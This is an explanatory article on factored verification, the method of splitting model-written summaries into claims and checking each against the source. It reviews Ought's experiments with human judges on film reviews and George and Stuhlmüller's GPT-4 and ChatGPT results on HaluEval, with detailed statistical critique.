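# Factored Verification: Checking Model-Written Text Claim by Claim

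## What checking a text claim by claim means

Factored verification checks whether a text is faithful to its source documents. It splits the text into short claims, has a model or a person judge each claim separately against the documents, and combines the verdicts into a judgement on the whole text. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) uses the name for a procedure in which language models check summaries of academic papers. George and Stuhlmüller work at Elicit, a company whose software searches and summarises research literature. Ought, the non-profit research organisation from which Elicit grew, had already tried a version with human judges in 2019 and 2020. Researchers on automated fact-checking call much the same procedure "decompose-then-verify".

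An invented example shows the parts. Suppose the abstract of a study reads:

> We randomly assigned 84 night-shift nurses at two hospitals to a 20-minute nap at 3 a.m. or to no nap. Among nurses under 40, those who napped reacted faster in a test at the end of the shift. Among older nurses, reaction times did not differ. Both groups reported the same level of sleepiness.

A language model produces this summary:

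> A trial randomly assigned 84 night-shift nurses to a 20-minute nap or to no nap. The nurses who napped reacted faster in a test at the end of the shift, although they felt no less sleepy.

Almost all of it is right, but the second sentence wrongly extends a result to all the nurses when the abstract reports it only for those under 40.

Language models often broaden findings when they summarise. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. When summarising abstracts, six of the ten models produced summaries that were significantly more likely than the abstracts to state results in a general form, for instance by dropping a quantifier or putting a past-tense finding in the present tense. Summaries from the Claude models showed no significant difference.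 All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current systems, but this kind of error is realistic to plant in an example.

### The four stages

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) divides the procedure into four steps. The checker splits the text into claims (decomposition), selects evidence (retrieval), judges each claim (verification) and combines the verdicts (aggregation).

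The splitting falls to a decomposer, which is the model or procedure that turns a text into claims. A claim is a short statement that someone can judge on its own as true or false, or as supported or not. From the summary of the nap study a decomposer might produce four:

1. The participants in the trial were 84 night-shift nurses.
2. The trial randomly assigned the nurses to a 20-minute nap or to no nap.
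3. The nurses who napped reacted faster in a test at the end of the shift.
4. The nurses who napped felt no less sleepy than the nurses who did not nap.

The decomposer had to reword claim 4 to name the nurses, because "They felt no less sleepy" means little without the rest of the sentence.

There is no single correct way to split a text into claims. When Hu and colleagues ran three decomposers on the same set of short statements from Wikipedia, the average number of claims per statement ranged from 2.6 to 3.9. In one experiment, George and Stuhlmüller asked a model to list all the claims in a summary. In another, they treated every sentence as a claim, which saved computing costs and, they expected, lost little accuracy. In the nap summary, that shortcut would treat claims 3 and 4 as a single claim, although one is wrong and the other is right.

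The next stage is finding the evidence for or against each claim. The source is the document or documents against which the verifier judges a claim, and here it is the abstract. The relevant part is the second and third sentences for claim 3 and the last sentence for claim 4. This stage takes little work when the source has four sentences, but it matters more when a summary covers eight abstracts. For those summaries, George and Stuhlmüller gave the verifier only the abstracts cited in the sentence being checked. In open fact-checking, nobody supplies a source, so this stage becomes a search. Hu and colleagues, for example, took the top three Wikipedia articles or the top ten Google results for each claim.

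*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice of evidence separately from the splitting of text into claims. Annotators marked the smallest set of sentences that justified a verdict on each piece of a Twitter rumour. This let the researchers compare a model given those sentences with a model given the same full block of evidence for every piece. Studying the two steps separately makes sense because a well-split text can still be checked against poorly chosen evidence. If the evidence selected for claim 4 left out the abstract's last sentence, even a faultless verifier would reject a claim that the abstract supports.

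The verifier is the model or person that judges a single claim against the source. Many automatic verifiers perform natural language inference, which means deciding whether one passage (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). Here the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. The output can be a yes or no, or a score between 0 and 1. George and Stuhlmüller asked the base version of GPT-4 whether the document supports the claim, and used the probability it assigned to the word "Yes" as the score. They could not get these probabilities from ChatGPT, so they asked it for its reasoning, with quotations, and then for a yes or no.

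The right answer for claim 3 is no. The abstract supports it for the younger nurses, but George and Stuhlmüller counted a partly supported claim as unsupported in the prompt they used for academic papers. In the same prompt, they asked the model for a critique explaining what is wrong with the claim and for a corrected version. Here the model would explain in its critique that the result held only for nurses under 40.

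A verifier can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm by flagging a claim that the source supports, such as claim 1, or it can commit a miss by accepting a claim that the source does not support, such as claim 3.

Whoever judges claim 3 needs only that claim and two sentences of the abstract, not the other three claims or the purpose of the summary. In the literature on splitting up tasks, a model or person that does one small piece of the work with limited context is called a base node.

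An aggregation rule then combines the verdicts on the claims into a verdict on the text. Under the weakest-link rule, which Ought (2020) applied to human judges' verdicts on arguments about film reviews, the text fails if any claim fails. The product rule multiplies the probabilities that each claim is correct to get a probability that the whole text is correct. The harmonic mean is an average that gives low scores more weight than high ones. Hu and colleagues prefer it to the minimum because a single verifier mistake can determine the minimum. A plain count is the number of unsupported claims, which is one for the nap summary.

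No rule for combining the results has become standard. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, accept a statement as true if and only if all its parts are true, which is the weakest-link rule written as a logical AND. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses the AND for single statements and the harmonic mean for long responses.

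The obvious alternative to splitting is a whole-text check, in which the verifier compares the entire summary with the source and gives one verdict. Hu and colleagues use this as their baseline. For two sentences about nurses, it would probably work as well and take less computation. Splitting is meant to help with longer texts, which give a verifier more to keep track of at once. Elicit argues in *Factored Verification*, a short post on the work, that a single claim is easier than a whole summary for a model to correct and for a person to check.

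### Unsupported and false

A verifier that rejects claim 3 has found that the abstract does not support it, but has not checked whether short naps actually speed up the reactions of nurses over 40.

"Hallucination" is the usual word for a language model's fabrications. George and Stuhlmüller call a claim hallucinated if the source material provided does not support it, "even if it could be supported with other sources". In their example, a source discusses how a public transport policy was carried out, and a summary infers that the policy aimed at sustainability. Unless the source names that aim, the claim is a hallucination, even if the policy did have that aim.

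The same could happen with the nap study. Suppose the full paper reports that the nap group was faster on average across all 84 nurses. Claim 3 would then be true, but the abstract would still not support it. A claim can also be false even though the abstract supports it. If the abstract contained a misprint and only 48 nurses took part, claim 1 would be false, but a verifier working correctly would pass it.

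Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the two criteria into symbols. Let R be the reference (the source, in the present terms) and let c be a claim in an answer. R ⊨ c means that R provides sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. The criteria are:

- Reference faithfulness: the answer is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim c with R ⊭ c.
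- Factual correctness: the answer is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim c with R ⊨ ¬c, or at least one specific factual claim, such as a date or a name, that is untrue.

R ⊭ c is the weaker condition, since a reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. The two criteria give the same result for a correct answer that adds nothing, an answer that contradicts the reference, and a correct answer with a false detail added. They differ on a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference. Such an answer fails under the first criterion and passes under the second.

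Whether a verifier checks factual correctness or faithfulness can depend on how its instructions are worded. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, then compared those labels with the verdicts of seven language models. For most pairings of a judging model with an answering model, the verdicts agreed better with the human labels when the prompt asked about factual correctness instead of faithfulness. They point out that splitting an answer into claims does not remove the problem, because it doesn't settle which criterion each claim is judged by. They also accept that faithfulness is often the intended criterion for summaries.

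*HalluLens* (2025) also separates hallucination from factual error and ties hallucination to consistency with a source, but it counts the model's training data as part of that source, along with the user's input. No verifier could read all of that for each claim. George and Stuhlmüller's narrower definition is more practical because the source is at hand and the verifier, at least in principle, needs to know nothing about the subject. For example, someone who has never read a sleep study can see that a claim leaves out "among nurses under 40".

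### Factored cognition and weak overseers

Factored verification is one application of what Ought calls factored cognition, which means breaking sophisticated thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person with a computer and 15 minutes can answer some questions but not others, such as a technical question in an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose that person could delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who each have 15 minutes of their own time but return an answer at once, and that every copy could delegate to 100 more, and so on. Ought asks which problems such a tree of workers could solve, and which it could not solve however large it grew. No worker spends more than 15 minutes, and most never learn what the original question was. Ought (2018) hoped that the tasks could be small enough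 for people "who don't know the big picture" to supervise them.

That hope interests AI safety researchers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, relies on people to rate a model's output, so it can only work as well as those people can tell good work from bad. George and Stuhlmüller ran into this limit early, when the non-expert contractors they hired to evaluate academic claims agreed with one another on the unsupported ones only 38% of the time. Hiring specialists would help, but not if models came to surpass the best of them. The problem of giving accurate feedback to systems that outperform their supervisors is called scalable oversight.

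One proposed answer is to split the work, because an overseer who could not have written a long technical text, and could not follow all of it, might still be able to judge one claim in it against one passage. Elicit goes further and presents the method as a way for weak models, or "weakly aligned" ones whose behaviour only loosely matches their designers' intentions, to supervise stronger models. The company says the method inherits this benefit from factored cognition, which is a reason to test it but does not replace experiments. Summaries are also a favourable case because the overseer can check every claim against a source document, which a strategic plan or a new mathematical idea does not have.

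Factored verification differs from factored generation, which splits a question into subquestions, answers each separately and merges the results. Factored verification takes a finished text from any author, however capable, and splits only the checking.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a move from the first approach to one related to the second. Ought called the new approach factored evaluation: judges evaluate an expert's work, each seeing only one piece of it. In a factored generation experiment, a participant asked for the nouns in a sentence had to list them. In the factored evaluation version, the participant chose the better of two proposed answers. Ought made the change partly because it expected checking an answer to be easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku.

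The experiments have to settle two questions. The first is how reliable the checks are, counting both false alarms and misses, because an easy check is of little use if its verdicts are wrong. The second is whether open-ended text bears out the expectation that checking in pieces is easier for a weak base node than answering in pieces.

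## Ought's film-review experiment with human judges

Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation in March 2019. Two of its four reasons were that it expected checking to be easier than answering and that it had found factored generation took too much work. In late 2018 it had run seven one-hour online sessions in which seven to ten people worked together on questions, mostly reading comprehension from the SAT, the American college admission test. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each small piece. Ought reported at the time that a question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, and that the groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted.

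To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit, who answered the less informative subquestions outright. An adversary could then pick which of the remaining subquestions to split, and win by finding one where splitting failed. Ought realised that this game would be close to factored evaluation.

The remaining reasons concerned using experts and training models. Some experts, human or machine, can already answer hard questions well, and Ought saw no point in rebuilding their answers from small pieces as long as someone could evaluate them. A model can be trained to imitate records of people answering questions in pieces, but if it cannot imitate them exactly, the records do not show which departures are harmless and which are serious. A judge's choice between two answers can provide this missing information as a reward signal.

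In the new experiments, a judge had to decide, for example, what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters of the review, but two experts could read all of it, and each proposed an answer. One expert was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started a new round, in which a different judge had to choose between an honest and a malicious answer to that question. This continued until a judge could choose without asking anything. The experts could not misquote the review or misstate where a quotation came from.

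Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* gives another example. Project Habakkuk was a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice, and a judge must decide whether it could have worked without reading the Wikipedia article about it. The judge asks experts for the best argument that one answer is better than the other, and then asks how strong that argument is. A second judge sees only the question about strength and the experts' replies to it. Withholding the article from the judges imitates a situation in which experts, or future models, know far more than the person supervising them.

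By October 2019 Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably on these texts. The trees of questions grew large here too, which weakened one of the reasons for the switch. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments and 42 subquestions for more than two months without answering the original question. Ought had hoped that good questioning strategies would emerge as people played, but those that emerged were mostly tailored to the rules of the game and to Pitchfork reviews. Ought decided to devise strategies itself and test them on small trees. One existing idea was to have the experts write out a complete argument in a standard format before it was checked. The film-review experiment, which Ought published in January 2020, works much like this.

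### An argument in five steps

In each trial, an expert read a random review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or just as sure that it was false, and this estimate served as the correct answer. One root claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The same expert then built an argument for the claim, which Ought called a claim tree, even if the claim was false. A second expert who had read the review tried to undermine the argument with rebuttal quotes, which had to be passages from the review.

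Every root claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, there was a layer of subclaims between the root claim and the quotations.

One depth-2 tree, which Ought gives in simplified form, had this root claim: the reviewer is glad that the film's political statement reached audiences around the world although China banned the film. It rested on four subclaims:

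1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about the interpretation of Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes the politically charged reception of the film.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

This tree has five steps. For the top step, judges saw the root claim, the four subclaims and the rebuttal quotes, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. For each of the other four steps, judges saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was given those quotations. They answered with a percentage and a written explanation. Each screen showed only one step. By contrast, in debate, a related proposal in which two experts argue before a judge, the judge usually looks at the whole exchange before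 choosing a winner.

Under the weakest-link rule, the tree passes only if all five steps pass. This tree should have failed at the top step. The reviewer was excited that the film's artistic treatment of history was spreading, and none of the subclaims links that excitement to the film's politics. The judges missed this gap, so the tree passed even though its root claim was false.

### From percentages to verdicts

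At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their percentages into one verdict by taking the value at a chosen percentile and accepting the step if that value exceeded a chosen threshold. In an invented example, four judges put a step at 20%, 65%, 70% and 80%. The 25th percentile is 53.75%, so the step passes if the threshold is 50%. The median is 67.5%, so it fails if the threshold is 75%. The 1st percentile is 21.35%, barely above the lowest judgement, so the step fails even at a threshold of 29%. Ought reported results for all three combinations of percentile and threshold, and the choice of combination greatly affected the results.

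Ought built trees for 51 reviews and analysed only the 49 in which every step had at least four judgements. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgements: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 on the 207 steps at depth 2.

Ought scored the procedure as a classifier of root claims. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. In Ought's usage, a "false positive" is a false claim that the procedure accepts (a miss, in fact-checking terms), and a "false negative" is a true claim that it rejects (a false alarm). Ought cared most about avoiding misses, so for each depth it searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

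| Depth | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, not 49.)

Depth 0 tested whether people could guess the answers without any evidence, and they could not. The median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when participants had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. The perfect precision at this depth is based on only two accepted claims. The accuracy of 0.55 also means little, because rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51.

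Quotations helped judges who had not read a review tell some true claims about it from false ones. At depth 1, a judge saw up to 200 characters supporting the claim and 200 against it, from reviews that could run to about 5,000 characters, and the verdicts were better than chance over a range of settings. This is the main encouraging result for weak base nodes, but it is modest, because more than half of the true claims failed even with the settings that Ought picked as best.

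It is much less clear whether splitting the argument further helped. Depth 1 is the experiment's closest equivalent to an unsplit check, because a single judge sees the entire argument. Depths 1 and 2 each accepted eleven trees, and they differ by one miss. Ought says the results do not show whether the two depths differ significantly. The comparison also slightly favoured depth 2, where the judges of the top step could read up to 400 characters of subclaims as well as 200 of rebuttals, although some of the extra text was only a template. No group of judges read the whole review, so the experiment has no whole-text check to compare these results with.

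### How much depends on the settings

Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, and the same trees served both for choosing the settings and for scoring them. Any search of this kind will find some settings that look good by luck. It had set a threshold in advance, from earlier work, but the experiment had changed too much for that threshold to be useful. The three further settings it reported for depth 2 give an idea of how much the choice matters:

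| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Someone choosing the settings in advance might well have picked the middle row, where a step passes if about three quarters of its judges think it more likely true than false. With those settings, four in ten accepted claims were false.

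High precision appeared only at the 1st percentile, where the verdict on a step is close to that of its most sceptical judge. A depth-2 tree had about 32 judgements on average, and at the best setting it passed only if almost all of them were above 23%. The rule therefore depends on the lowest judgements across people as well as across steps. This makes the result sensitive to the number of judges per step, which Ought did not hold constant, because a step with ten judges is more likely to have a sceptic among them than a step with four.

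The sample is also too small to establish an error rate for the method or to rank depth 2 above depth 1. The precision of 0.91 at depth 2 comes from ten correct acceptances out of eleven. A standard 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 62% to 98%, and it does not account for the fitting.

One result depends less on the search. Ought took the 25th percentile of the judgements for each step and looked at the lowest-scoring step in each tree. That step scored below 25% in nine of the 25 trees with false root claims, but in only one of the 24 trees with true root claims. In the other 16 trees with false root claims, no step looked that weak to the judges.

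### Why the judges disagreed and went wrong

Judges given the same step and the same evidence differed widely, whereas Ought had expected occasional slips that pooling several judgements would smooth out. The judges also tended to believe the claims. The mean judgement was above 50% for most steps, even where the expert had written the claim to be false, so a rule based on the mean would have produced more misses. Some true claims received high scores from nearly all the judges, but no false claim was rejected with similar agreement. The experts who wrote the false claims thought them more obviously false than the judges did.

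This matters for any scheme that relies on many small judgements. If a weak base node makes occasional random mistakes, a vote among several will usually cancel them out, but a vote does much less for judges who share a tendency to believe what they read. Ought suspected that its instructions had partly caused the problem and suggested starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

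Ought looked more closely at the mistakes made at the middle setting, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. It discussed nine misses, although the precision and recall it reported for that setting imply eight. In eight of the nine, judges had failed to notice that part of a claim had no evidence behind it, as with the film that China banned. The fault in that tree was in the step from the subclaims to the root claim, so checking each subclaim alone could not have found it. The judges of that top step could have found it, but they had to notice an omission that nothing on the page indicated. The second expert did not help either, because no passage of the review states that the subclaims leave out the reviewer's reason for being glad.

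Eight of the nine trees, mostly the same ones, also contained steps that were still too complex. Judges had to weigh a rebuttal against a quotation, or decide whether the exact wording of a claim went a little further than its evidence. Cutting an argument into short passages limited how much the judges had to read, but these judgements were still difficult.

Other misses came from quotations whose meaning depended on the rest of the review. One false root claim, again simplified, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described "a movie about slumming brats". "Kids" and "brats" might mean teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults, and various remarks in the review suggest as much, including one that a member of the group is a college graduate. Ought describes the pattern with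 probabilities. If S is the false claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The quotation makes the claim look probable, even though it is very improbable given the full text. Sometimes a 300-character rebuttal would have shown this, but the limit was 200. In other cases, the relevant remarks were scattered across the whole review, so no short quotation could convey them.

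The same thing could happen with the invented abstract about napping nurses. "Those who napped reacted faster" seems to support a claim about all the nurses if the words "Among nurses under 40" are left out. A verifier with the whole abstract can find the missing words, but Ought's judges could not check for missing context because they depended on two experts to select their evidence. This part of the failure is therefore less relevant to a system that gives its verifier the whole source, as George and Stuhlmüller's did with abstracts, than to one that retrieves a few short passages.

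Ought counted twelve false alarms. Mistakes by the people who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of them. Some had chosen quotations that gave too little support, worded a claim poorly, or written a subclaim that was more specific than necessary. Under the weakest-link rule, an overly specific subclaim can cause a true root claim to be rejected. In five of the twelve, it was also unclear whether the root claim was true, and Ought was similarly unsure whether three of the root claims behind the misses were false. Better judges could not have removed those errors, because the correct answers were uncertain.

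Indirect evidence contributed to six of the false alarms. Ought illustrates this with a paragraph from a review of a film whose heroine, Ruth, puts up with one indignity after another: a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke, a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of the book she is reading. The paragraph as a whole conveys that the reviewer likes the film, but hardly any single sentence does, so an expert arguing that the review is positive has nothing short to quote.

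Ought proposed handling such cases with a deeper tree, in which further subclaims could spell out the nuances. It also proposed rebuttals in the form of claims and better quality control of the trees, among other remedies, but tested none of them. Under the weakest-link rule, a deeper tree gives judges more chances to reject a sound argument. If judges accepted a valid step 85% of the time, and their mistakes on different steps were independent, a sound argument of four steps would pass about 52% of the time (0.85⁴), and one of twenty steps about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰). Greater depth can help only if it makes each step easy enough to judge to outweigh the extra chances of rejection.

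It is also unclear how far the results apply to other arguments. The person who built each tree also wrote its root claim, and was told to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. The builders were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. Many judges saw several steps of the same tree, so they sometimes had more context than Ought intended, although Ought avoided this where it could and discarded the judgements of people who reported it. All the claims stayed close to the text of a single short review, but Ought hoped eventually to handle a larger set of claims with a depth-5 tree, and to have judges with no knowledge of a field spot-check complex arguments by its experts.

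Ought did not continue in that direction. It had ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, shortly before it published these results, and went on to build Elicit, at first as a tool for forecasters. Wei Dai, commenting below *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) on the forum LessWrong, said the experiments did not seem very conclusive and asked whether this was the final update.

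Ought gave a partial explanation two and a half years later, in its August 2022 *AMA*, a question-and-answer session. It wrote that choosing the right task for the early experiments had been about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, the researchers could not easily tell whether the mechanism did not work or whether a simpler task would have tested it more fairly. The findings "seemed brittle" to them and depended heavily on assumptions about the task.

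## Detecting false summaries in the HaluEval benchmark

In 2023, George and Stuhlmüller used language models for every step of the work. They first had to measure how well the method detects errors, which required texts with labelled errors. They used the news summaries from *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which pairs correct answers, dialogue replies and news summaries with false versions. The verifier received a news article and one claim at a time, so unlike Ought's judges, it had the whole source. The models were GPT-4 and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which newer models have long since replaced, so the results are now more useful for comparing methods than for judging how good such checks can be.

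### From claims to a verdict

George and Stuhlmüller used one prompt to list the claims in a summary and another to check each claim. They used the base version of GPT-4, which continues a text instead of answering a user, and gave it several worked examples and a remark that a claim is sometimes "very subtly wrong". GPT-4's score for a claim was the probability it assigned to "Yes". ChatGPT gave its reasoning and a "Yes" or "No", which they converted to 1 or 0.

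For a summary of n claims, the product rule then gives:

P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)

If this product falls below a threshold θ, the summary counts as hallucinated. Both the preprint and the published workshop paper by George and Stuhlmüller give the opposite rule, that a summary counts as hallucinated if the product is greater than θ. This must be a slip, because a high product means that the verifier rated every claim as well supported. Following the printed rule would have turned their best accuracy of 76.2% into 23.8%.

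Suppose a summary has five claims, and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.60. The product is about 0.54, but it would be 0.89 without the last claim. The summary passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.6.

George and Stuhlmüller set θ from GPT-4's average scores for faithful and hallucinated summaries in a sample of 1,000 items, then tested the method on 4,000 others. This avoids the weakness of Ought's analysis, which chose its settings and scored them on the same trees. They do not report θ, but its value makes no difference for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's scores are all ones and zeros, so their product is 1 if every verdict is "Yes" and 0 otherwise, which is the weakest-link rule.

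### Longer summaries get lower scores

Every additional claim lowers the product, even if the claim is sound. Ten supported claims at 0.95 each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Twelve such claims give 0.54, the same score as the five-claim summary with one doubtful claim.

When each claim gets a yes-or-no verdict and one rejection flags the whole text, false alarms become more likely as the number of claims grows, as they would in a deeper version of Ought's trees. If a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it flags 14% of fully supported texts with five claims (1 − 0.97⁵) and 46% of those with twenty (1 − 0.97²⁰).

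George and Stuhlmüller do not report how many claims their summaries contained, but other figures allow a rough estimate. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026), a study of the labels in this and similar benchmarks, reports that HaluEval's summaries have 3.6 sentences on average. The same study split summary sentences from two other datasets into the smallest possible facts and got about five per sentence. At 4.7 facts per sentence, the lower of its two averages, a HaluEval summary would yield 17 claims, and a 3% false-alarm rate per claim would flag 40% of accurate summaries. If each sentence counted as one claim, about 10% would be flagged, but the error rate per claim would probably be higher because a whole sentence is harder to judge.

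The geometric mean, another aggregation rule, is the nth root of the product, so it does not fall just because a text is longer. It gives 0.88 for the summary with the doubtful claim and 0.95 for the ten sound claims. However, it can stay high when a long text contains a single false claim. For nineteen claims at 0.98 and one at 0.05, the geometric mean is 0.84, while the product is 0.03.

The product is exact only if the claims are right or wrong independently of one another, which George and Stuhlmüller assumed "for simplicity". In practice, a model that misreads an article may get several claims wrong at once, and a model that stays close to its wording may get them all right. Without the assumption, the probability that all the claims are correct can lie anywhere between these limits:

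max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all correct) ≤ min pᵢ

For the five-claim example the limits are 0.49 and 0.60, so the product of 0.54 cannot be far off. For ten claims at 0.95 the limits are 0.50 and 0.95, and the product of 0.60 is near the lower limit. If sound claims tend to occur together, the product is too low, especially for long summaries. A fitted threshold can compensate if every score is too low by the same amount, but not if the error grows with the length of the summary.

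The verifier's mistakes may also be correlated. With a 3% false-alarm rate per claim and twenty claims per text, it could flag as few as 3% of sound texts, if the false alarms all fall in the same texts, or as many as 60%, if no text has more than one. When mistakes cluster, the verifier flags fewer sound texts but also misses more faulty ones. A verifier that misses 30% of unsupported claims would pass a summary containing two of them 9% of the time if the misses were independent, but up to 30% of the time if one misunderstood passage caused both.

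### What splitting added for each model

George and Stuhlmüller compared Factored Verification with two methods that give a single verdict on the whole summary. Few-shot prompting showed the model worked examples first, while chain-of-thought prompting had it write out its reasoning before the verdict. They also had ChatGPT list and check all the claims in a single reply.

| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
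|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, one verdict | 30.9% | 58.5% |
| Chain of thought, one verdict | 75.5% | 61.2% |
| One prompt that lists and checks all claims | not tested | 63.3% |
| A separate prompt for each claim | 76.2% | 71.2% |

For GPT-4, splitting added 0.7 points to the chain-of-thought result, or 28 more correct verdicts out of 4,000. If the two accuracies came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

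√(0.762 × 0.238 / 4000 + 0.755 × 0.245 / 4000) ≈ 0.0096

or about one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 2.6 points, so the gain is well within sampling error. Both methods presumably judged the same summaries, which would allow a more sensitive test, but that test needs the number of summaries on which only one method was right. The gain would be significant only if this number were below about 200. Two methods that each get almost a quarter of the summaries wrong are unlikely to agree so closely.

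ChatGPT's gain of ten points has an interval of roughly 8 to 12 points, so chance cannot explain it. Another flaw in the comparison is that the 61.2% chain-of-thought score comes from an earlier run by Li and colleagues. When George and Stuhlmüller repeated the few-shot test with ChatGPT, they got 59.9% rather than 58.5%. A similar discrepancy in the chain-of-thought test would account for only a small part of the gain.

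The single-prompt test better shows what the separate prompts contributed, because ChatGPT listed the claims in both cases. Separate prompts raised accuracy by 7.9 points, plus or minus about two. With a separate prompt, the model judges each claim without seeing the other claims or its own earlier verdicts. It also rereads the article and writes an explanation with quotations for each claim, which takes much more computation. The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from isolating the claims and how much from the extra reading and writing. Later experiments have tested more widely whether weaker verifiers gain more from splitting.

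Splitting summaries into claims may have helped ChatGPT mainly by reducing misses. With the few-shot prompt, Li and colleagues counted 3,868 false summaries that ChatGPT failed to recognise. Its accuracy of 58.5% on 10,000 summaries implies about 4,150 errors in total, so more than nine in ten were misses. A model that usually accepts whole summaries has a lot to gain from checking each claim. George and Stuhlmüller report only accuracies for the split check, so it is unclear how many new false alarms it raised.

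GPT-4's few-shot score of 30.9% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, since about half the summaries are false. With 4,000 items, chance could hardly move a guesser's score by more than two points, so GPT-4 must have been systematically giving the wrong answer or giving many answers that the scoring program could not use. If every answer was a clear "Yes" or "No", reversing them all would have produced 69.1%. One possible cause is that "Yes" in this prompt, which Li and colleagues wrote, means that the summary contains a hallucination. George and Stuhlmüller ruled out a general fault in their code by running it with ChatGPT, and suspected that the prompt had "idiosyncratic limitations". Whatever the cause, the score does not measure how well GPT-4 could check an unsplit summary, so the 45-point gap between it and the split check should not count as evidence for splitting.

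### How good are HaluEval's labels?

The correct summaries were written by people and come with 10,000 news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail collection. To make the false ones, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT each article with its correct summary and asked for a plausible but wrong version, at most about five words longer than the original summary. ChatGPT could add information that might be true but did not follow from the article, make something up, or contradict the article. It wrote two versions for each article, each under a different style of instruction, and then chose the more plausible one. No person checked these summaries, because the human labellers worked only on a separate part of HaluEval, which contains ChatGPT's replies to general requests. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the false texts depends on how well ChatGPT followed complex instructions, and that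 the texts still need quality control.

One of the examples in the paper's own prompts shows the problem. A news story reports that a dog walker found a chameleon with broken legs in Marl Park, that the animal did not survive, and that an animal charity called it an abandoned and neglected pet. According to the "hallucinated" summary, a chameleon found in a Cardiff park died after its owners had abandoned and neglected it. This goes slightly too far, since an inspector said only that the owners might have released it. But the "right" summary also has an unsupported detail. It places the discovery in Cardiff Bay, and the story as printed in the prompt never mentions Cardiff. The few-shot prompt with which GPT-4 did so badly also includes this example.

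At least one of the published counts must be wrong, because Li and colleagues attribute 3,106 of ChatGPT's misses to summaries with plausible additions but list only 2,614 such summaries in the whole benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues checked the labels more systematically by having five openly available models judge each sentence of each summary. In 14% of the summaries that HaluEval counts as faithful, all five models flagged at least one sentence. The researchers reviewed 25 of these summaries by hand and found that 24 of the 27 flagged sentences were unfaithful. Some contained boilerplate or navigation text from the news websites. The 25 summaries were not chosen at random, but if they are typical, about one in eight "faithful" labels is wrong. A perfect verifier would then score about 94%. It would score lower if the "faithful" summaries contain other errors that the five models did not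 all notice, or if some of the "false" summaries are faithful.

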